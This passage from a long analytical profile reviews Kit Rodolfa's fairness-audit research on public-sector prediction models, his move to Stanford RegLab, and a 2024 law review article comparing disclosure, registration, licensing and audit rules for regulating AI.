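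They instead used the false omission rate, which was 5.6% for Black people and 3.5% for white people, and counted the ratio of 1.6 as bias in the model. But when a list holds 150 of about 400,000 people, each group's false omission rate is almost exactly the share of that group who return, whichever people the model picks. Even if all 150 places had gone to Black people who later returned, their rate would have fallen by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The later Los Angeles study compared recall directly, which works much better for a short list.

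The second audit covered a model that predicts which patients will drop out of care at an HIV clinic. Under rules meant to imitate a clinician's judgment, the false omission rate was 10% for men and 6.4% for women. With the model, it was 8.9% and 5.7%. The model missed fewer people in both groups, and Saleiro and colleagues called it less biased for both, but the ratio of men's to women's rates stayed at 1.56. The ratio of white to Black patients' rates fell from 1.39 to 1.19, which is within the 80% rule's range.

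The third audit covered a model for identifying police officers at risk of harmful encounters with the public. Some of the audit's figures on age and race are identical to those for Los Angeles, almost certainly because of a copying error. Saleiro and colleagues concluded that current practice is usually much more biased than the models, but these three audits are weak evidence for such a broad claim.

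Even a well-chosen ratio depends on how the agency records need, as recall did in Johnson County. An audit also can't show why a gap exists or whether the program helps anyone. The pass range is the same whatever a group's size. In the example above, one more correct name from group B would lower its false negative rate to 75% and change the result from a fail to a pass.

### Five lessons from the field

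In his 2022 Data Day conference talk, *Responsible AI to Benefit Society*, Rodolfa drew five lessons from projects by DSSG and Ghani's group. Other teams did three of the projects. The first of these three produced a model that predicts water main breaks in Syracuse, New York. Rodolfa's lesson from it was to search hard for relevant data, because organizations scatter it across departments and may not have digitized all of it.

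The second lesson was to combine different kinds of data. A DSSG team in Baltimore used aerial photographs to find damaged roofs among the city's row houses. Adding the city's administrative records improved the model, even though the task looks like one for image analysis alone.

Rodolfa used the Los Angeles study to illustrate the third lesson, that a team can make a model fair if it sets fairness as an explicit goal. The wording on the slide, little or no loss of accuracy "in many cases", is more careful than his call the year before to stop assuming a trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

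The fourth lesson was that fairness depends on the whole system. In a Chicago project on childhood lead poisoning, also by another team, after the model produced its list, staff still had to schedule an inspection, carry it out and get any hazard removed. If families in some neighborhoods are harder to reach, for instance, a fair list can still lead to unequal protection.

The last lesson, from the Johnson County trial, was that a field trial should test whether the program helps people and which people it helps, as well as whether the model predicts correctly.

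### The "Thirteen Theses"

Adolfo De Unánue, a co-author of the training paper, has since used this body of work in a general theory of applied machine learning, which he and Sobrino present as thirteen theses in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026). They call machine learning "performative" because using a model changes the thing it predicts. For example, when a prosecutor's office ranks cases by score, staff give more attention to the top cases, which can change their outcomes. De Unánue and Sobrino therefore want organizations to judge a model by comparing the effects of using it with those of their current practice.

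De Unánue and Sobrino list DSSG and Aequitas among the sources of their practical lessons. They argue that courses should start from a decision and introduce techniques later, citing the 2019 training paper and a 2021 article on the same subject by Rodolfa and Ghani. One of their theses is that stakeholders should choose among objectives and fairness goals, much as the Los Angeles team left that choice to the City Attorney's Office.

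They also rely on the finding that models can often be made fairer with little loss of accuracy. They explain this by saying that analysts who vary the whole system, including its data and the definition of who is eligible, have far more options than a single model offers. The original studies give this explanation little support, because Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani closed the gaps just by changing cut-offs.

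The theses bear more directly on regulation. De Unánue and Sobrino object to rules that rely on auditing a system before it goes into use, because the system and the people it affects keep changing afterward. Saleiro and colleagues had already told policymakers to repeat their audits. De Unánue and Sobrino want continuous monitoring by a body that can also change the system's objectives. They present no new data for this and list case studies as the most important next step.

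## Stanford RegLab: work with Daniel Ho, AI regulation and present role

Rodolfa left Carnegie Mellon to become RegLab's research director, probably in 2022 or 2023. The slides for the 2022 Data Day talk give a Carnegie Mellon address. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence et al., 2023), a policy brief published in November, lists Rodolfa, one of its eleven authors, as RegLab's research director.

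Daniel Ho directs the lab and is a professor of law and political science, with a courtesy appointment in computer science, according to Stanford University. RegLab's engineers, data scientists, social scientists and lawyers work with federal, state and local agencies, according to Stanford Law School's page *Emily Robitschek*. The lab wants other governments to be able to adopt what it builds for one partner. For example, it used a system for searching statutes to help the San Francisco City Attorney modernize 16 million words of municipal code, according to Stanford Law School's *Stanford RegLab Names Preeti Hehmeyer as Executive Director*. In *What Is the Law?*, Surani, Gailmard and colleagues (2025) evidently present this same system. They thank Rodolfa for feedback but do not list him as an author.

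In his welcome interview with Stanford RegLab, Rodolfa said he was drawn to the job by the feedback loop between agency projects and research. A project quickly shows where existing methods fail, the failure raises a research question, and the answer improves later projects. The fairness studies at Carnegie Mellon had started this way. Rodolfa thought a lab between research and practice could have a wider effect than a team inside one agency. He also liked that RegLab starts from a partner's problem and then chooses a tool, though he warned that earning an agency's trust takes a lot of time.

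Rodolfa set out four goals for the lab:

- benefit society on a large scale, both through partners' programs and by showing that the methods work in other areas of policy
- train scientists and technologists for applied work
- teach partners what they can do with their data, how to be better buyers of technical tools, and why their own data systems need improving
- contribute to scientific knowledge, especially on questions that matter in practice

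The third goal is closely related to Rodolfa's work on AI regulation, because an agency that can't judge an AI product when it buys one will also struggle to regulate the company that sells it.

### Rules that miss their target

The 2023 brief summarizes a long law review article that appeared in December 2024. Neel Guha and Christie Lawrence were joint first authors, Rodolfa was fourth of eleven, and Ho was last. Their co-authors included computer scientists Percy Liang and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court.

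*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) responds to a rush of proposals in 2023. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked the Senate for AI safety standards, independent audits and a new agency to license advanced systems, and several senators had proposed something similar. The paper argues that such proposals often fail to fit the harm they target, or conflict with other values. It calls this the "regulatory alignment problem", after the AI alignment problem, the worry that an AI system will pursue something other than what people want.

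A rule is poorly matched to a harm when following it does little to protect the value it is meant to serve. Under US employment guidance, for instance, selecting a protected group at less than 80% of the majority's rate is a warning sign. Many companies use this threshold to test whether a hiring algorithm is fair, and Aequitas offers the same 80% range for its audits. Companies often pass the test by removing data that correlates with race or sex. If that data included the best predictor of job performance, the algorithm's predictions become less accurate for everyone, and hiring may be no fairer even though the ratio has improved.

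A company can also meet a technical requirement without protecting anyone. Differential privacy adds random noise to statistics to limit how much including one person's record can change the probability of any published result. Apart from a small allowance called *δ*, the probability can change by at most a factor of *e*<sup>*ε*</sup>, and the analyst chooses *ε*. Protection is strong when *ε* is 0.1, which makes the factor about 1.1, but almost absent when *ε* is 10, which makes it about 22,000. A law that requires differential privacy without limiting *ε* and *δ* would let a company choose values that give almost no protection.

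The most contentious example concerns biological weapons. In a class at MIT, students without a science background spent an hour asking chatbots for help in causing a pandemic, and the chatbots named four candidate pathogens and gave advice on obtaining them. News coverage added to calls for limits on large language models. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. They suggested that governments might achieve more by tightening controls on laboratories and the materials needed to make a pathogen.

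Their general point is sound, since what matters is how much a model adds to what people can already do. But the comparison used a chatbot from 2023, so it is weak evidence about later systems and can't show how much a stronger model would help someone whose experiment keeps failing. Guha and colleagues accept that the spread of such risks could justify some restrictions on future versions of the most advanced models.

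### Rules that conflict with other values

A well-aimed rule can still conflict with another. The Privacy Act of 1974 requires federal agencies to collect as little personal data as they can, while a later executive order required them to check whether their programs treat racial groups unequally. They can't easily do that without knowing people's race, and 21 of 25 agencies reported data problems that got in the way. The separate cut-offs in Rodolfa's fairness studies also required knowing people's race.

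Those studies measured the trade-off between fairness and accuracy and found it negligible, but the article measures few of the trade-offs it describes. For example, it warns that a requirement to explain predictions could push developers toward less accurate models. A footnote cites computer scientist Cynthia Rudin for the opposing view.

### Disclosure, registration, licensing and audits

Guha and colleagues examine four kinds of rule, which differ mainly in who gets the information and whether the government has to act before a system's release:

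| Rule | What it requires | Informs the public | Government review or approval | Applies before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers or users of AI publish information about it | Yes | No | No |
| Registration | They give the information to a regulator | No | Limited | Yes |
| Licensing | They get permission before building or releasing a system | Maybe | Yes | Yes |
| Auditing | An auditor checks the system against rules or standards | No | Yes | No |

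These are typical features, and real proposals often mix them.

For each kind, the article examines whether the necessary technical methods exist and whether the government could carry out the rule. All four need experts, and fewer than 1% of new PhDs in AI went into public service in 2022. A single new AI regulator would also have to absorb or coordinate the work of at least eight agencies that already oversee AI in areas such as medicine, housing, credit and self-driving cars.

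The US government struggled to disclose its own AI use, although disclosure looks easy for governments when companies do most of the work. A team of about 30 Stanford students had needed more than a year to compile a list of federal uses. When a 2020 executive order required agencies to publish their own lists, at best half of those with demonstrable uses did so. Customs and Border Protection left out its facial recognition system for travelers and added it only after researchers pointed out the omission. Guha and colleagues use this to show how unreliable disclosure can be, but it also shows that outsiders can use a public list to find an error and get it corrected.

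They conclude that disclosure works best when people can understand the information, act on it and verify it. A doctor deciding whether to order another test can use a model's error rate more easily than a description of its training data. Verification is often the weak point. US regulators stopped taking random samples of food to check nutrition labels, so the accuracy of about 500,000 labels came to depend largely on the food industry. Disclosure can also backfire. In several studies, advisers who revealed a conflict of interest then gave more biased advice, and their clients felt less comfortable rejecting it.

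The hard part of registration is deciding which models to include. Many proposals use a model's size or the amount of computing used to train it. Guha and colleagues object that better methods let smaller models match larger ones, and that users can make a model more capable after release by training it further or connecting it to other software. Companies can also design products to fall below a threshold, as Nvidia did with a slower chip after the United States restricted exports of powerful ones to China. A broad rule would cover too many models, since the website Hugging Face alone hosted more than 120,000.

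Regulators also have to enforce registration. Almost 55% of a sample of clinical trials broke federal rules on reporting results to a public database. Officials avoided imposing fines, which could have reached thousands of dollars a day, so the problem was enforcement more than the design of the rules. Registration has worked better for hedge funds, which misreported less after they had to register. An AI register would also let officials tell when several reports of harm concern the same model.

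Guha and colleagues are most critical of licensing. A crash test works because engineers know how people use cars, but a general-purpose language model has no single use to test. Developers also update their models often, so a regulator would have to decide which changes require a new license. Guha and colleagues fear that licensing would favor large companies that can afford the process. They also note that a bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would have covered only companies with many users and high sales. Those thresholds could miss a company like OpenAI, which was relatively obscure until it released ChatGPT.

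Their own evidence on licensing is more mixed than this assessment suggests. By August 2024 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 950 medical devices that use AI, the first in 1995. It had also begun to let manufacturers agree with it in advance on certain future updates. This shows that an agency can license AI when it knows what the product is for. The article also cites a median cost of $1.141 billion to bring a new drug to market as evidence that approval rules keep out competitors. But that figure covers research and development, so it is a poor guide to what a license for an AI model would cost.

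Audits need agreed standards and independent auditors. In finance, one body sets the rules for US companies' accounts and another sets the rules for auditing public companies. AI auditors have no equivalent, and there is a wide gap between values such as privacy or fairness and the methods for measuring them. Guha and colleagues warn in the brief that audits may become a formality if standards are loose and companies pay their own auditors.

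### What they recommend

Despite these criticisms, Guha and colleagues want the government to act, starting with rules that help it learn. The brief makes four recommendations:

- **Adverse event reporting.** An agency would collect reports of harm or dangerous behavior, such as a medical system's wrong diagnoses. It would pass each report to the responsible regulator, or identify a gap in the law if there was none. A simple register of models would help it find others with the same fault.
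- **Oversight of outside auditors.** A public body would supervise the auditors, as one already does for companies' financial accounts, so that officials could verify companies' claims without doing every audit themselves.
- **Stronger existing agencies.** Congress would add to the powers of agencies that already regulate AI, which should be faster than creating a new one.
- **Open choices between values.** Policymakers would decide how to balance fairness against privacy, for example, and not expect engineers to find a neutral answer.

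The last recommendation continues an idea from Rodolfa's Los Angeles project, which left the choice of fairness goal to the city. RegLab returned to the first recommendation in a June 2025 brief on adverse event reporting for AI.

Guha has since turned to rules for particular uses of AI, and Columbia Law School's page on him, *Neel Guha*, lists a work in progress called "Designing Application-Specific AI Regulation". Such rules would avoid the main technical objection to licensing, because a regulator who knows how an AI system will be used can write a test for that use.

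### The case for acting sooner

Supporters of licensing can reply that adverse event reporting works only after something has gone wrong. This is acceptable for wrong diagnoses, which are numerous and mostly limited in scale, so regulators can learn from early cases and prevent later ones. But the first report of a catastrophe would come too late. OpenAI researchers whom Guha and colleagues cite made a related case for licensing the most capable models before wide release. They added that developers might need a license even to build such a model, because someone could steal or leak it before release.

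Guha and colleagues answer that there is no agreed way to measure catastrophic risk, so a regulator could not write a clear standard for the license. The disagreement is partly about whether a rough standard is better than none. That depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much harm a bad licensing rule would do, and the article estimates neither.

Supporters can also reasonably argue that a threshold based on computing power may miss a small model that catches up later but can still cover the large model that first has a dangerous ability, which would give the government some time to prepare. The article's evidence that small models catch up is from early 2023 and does not show that they reach new abilities first.

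The government's capacity is not fixed either. The FDA developed its expertise in AI partly by regulating devices that use it, and Congress can pay for more experts. Guha and colleagues also set aside what Congress is able to pass, though they acknowledge that political constraints sometimes force policymakers to accept an imperfect rule.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) challenges the idea that safety rules weaken a country against its rivals. Abiri argues that governments afraid of losing an AI race have been removing safeguards in the name of security, even though those security problems call for stronger rules. Guha and colleagues are more cautious about regulation. They see competitiveness and safeguards as goals that can conflict, and worry that strict licensing would leave the United States behind countries without it.

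The article is most convincing about what a law must get right, such as whom it covers, who enforces it and how anyone checks compliance. It is less convincing as an argument for delay, because much of its evidence comes from other fields, such as food labels, drugs and hedge funds, and it does not account for the harm that might occur while the government gathers information.

### Present role and views on AI risk

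Rodolfa is now most likely RegLab's principal research scientist, the title listed on RegLab's staff page in May 2026. Stanford Impact Labs still listed Rodolfa as "Research Director" in August, but RegLab is the better authority on its own staff, and the Impact Labs page may be out of date.

In the RegLab interview, Rodolfa discussed the responsible use of data science but not AI safety or catastrophic risk. The 2024 article is cautious about catastrophic risk, but that is a joint position and does not show how likely Rodolfa personally thinks a catastrophe is. Its authors may not have agreed on everything. Cuéllar, for instance, had co-written a call for a national registry of large AI models in July 2023, but the article lists many practical problems with such registries.
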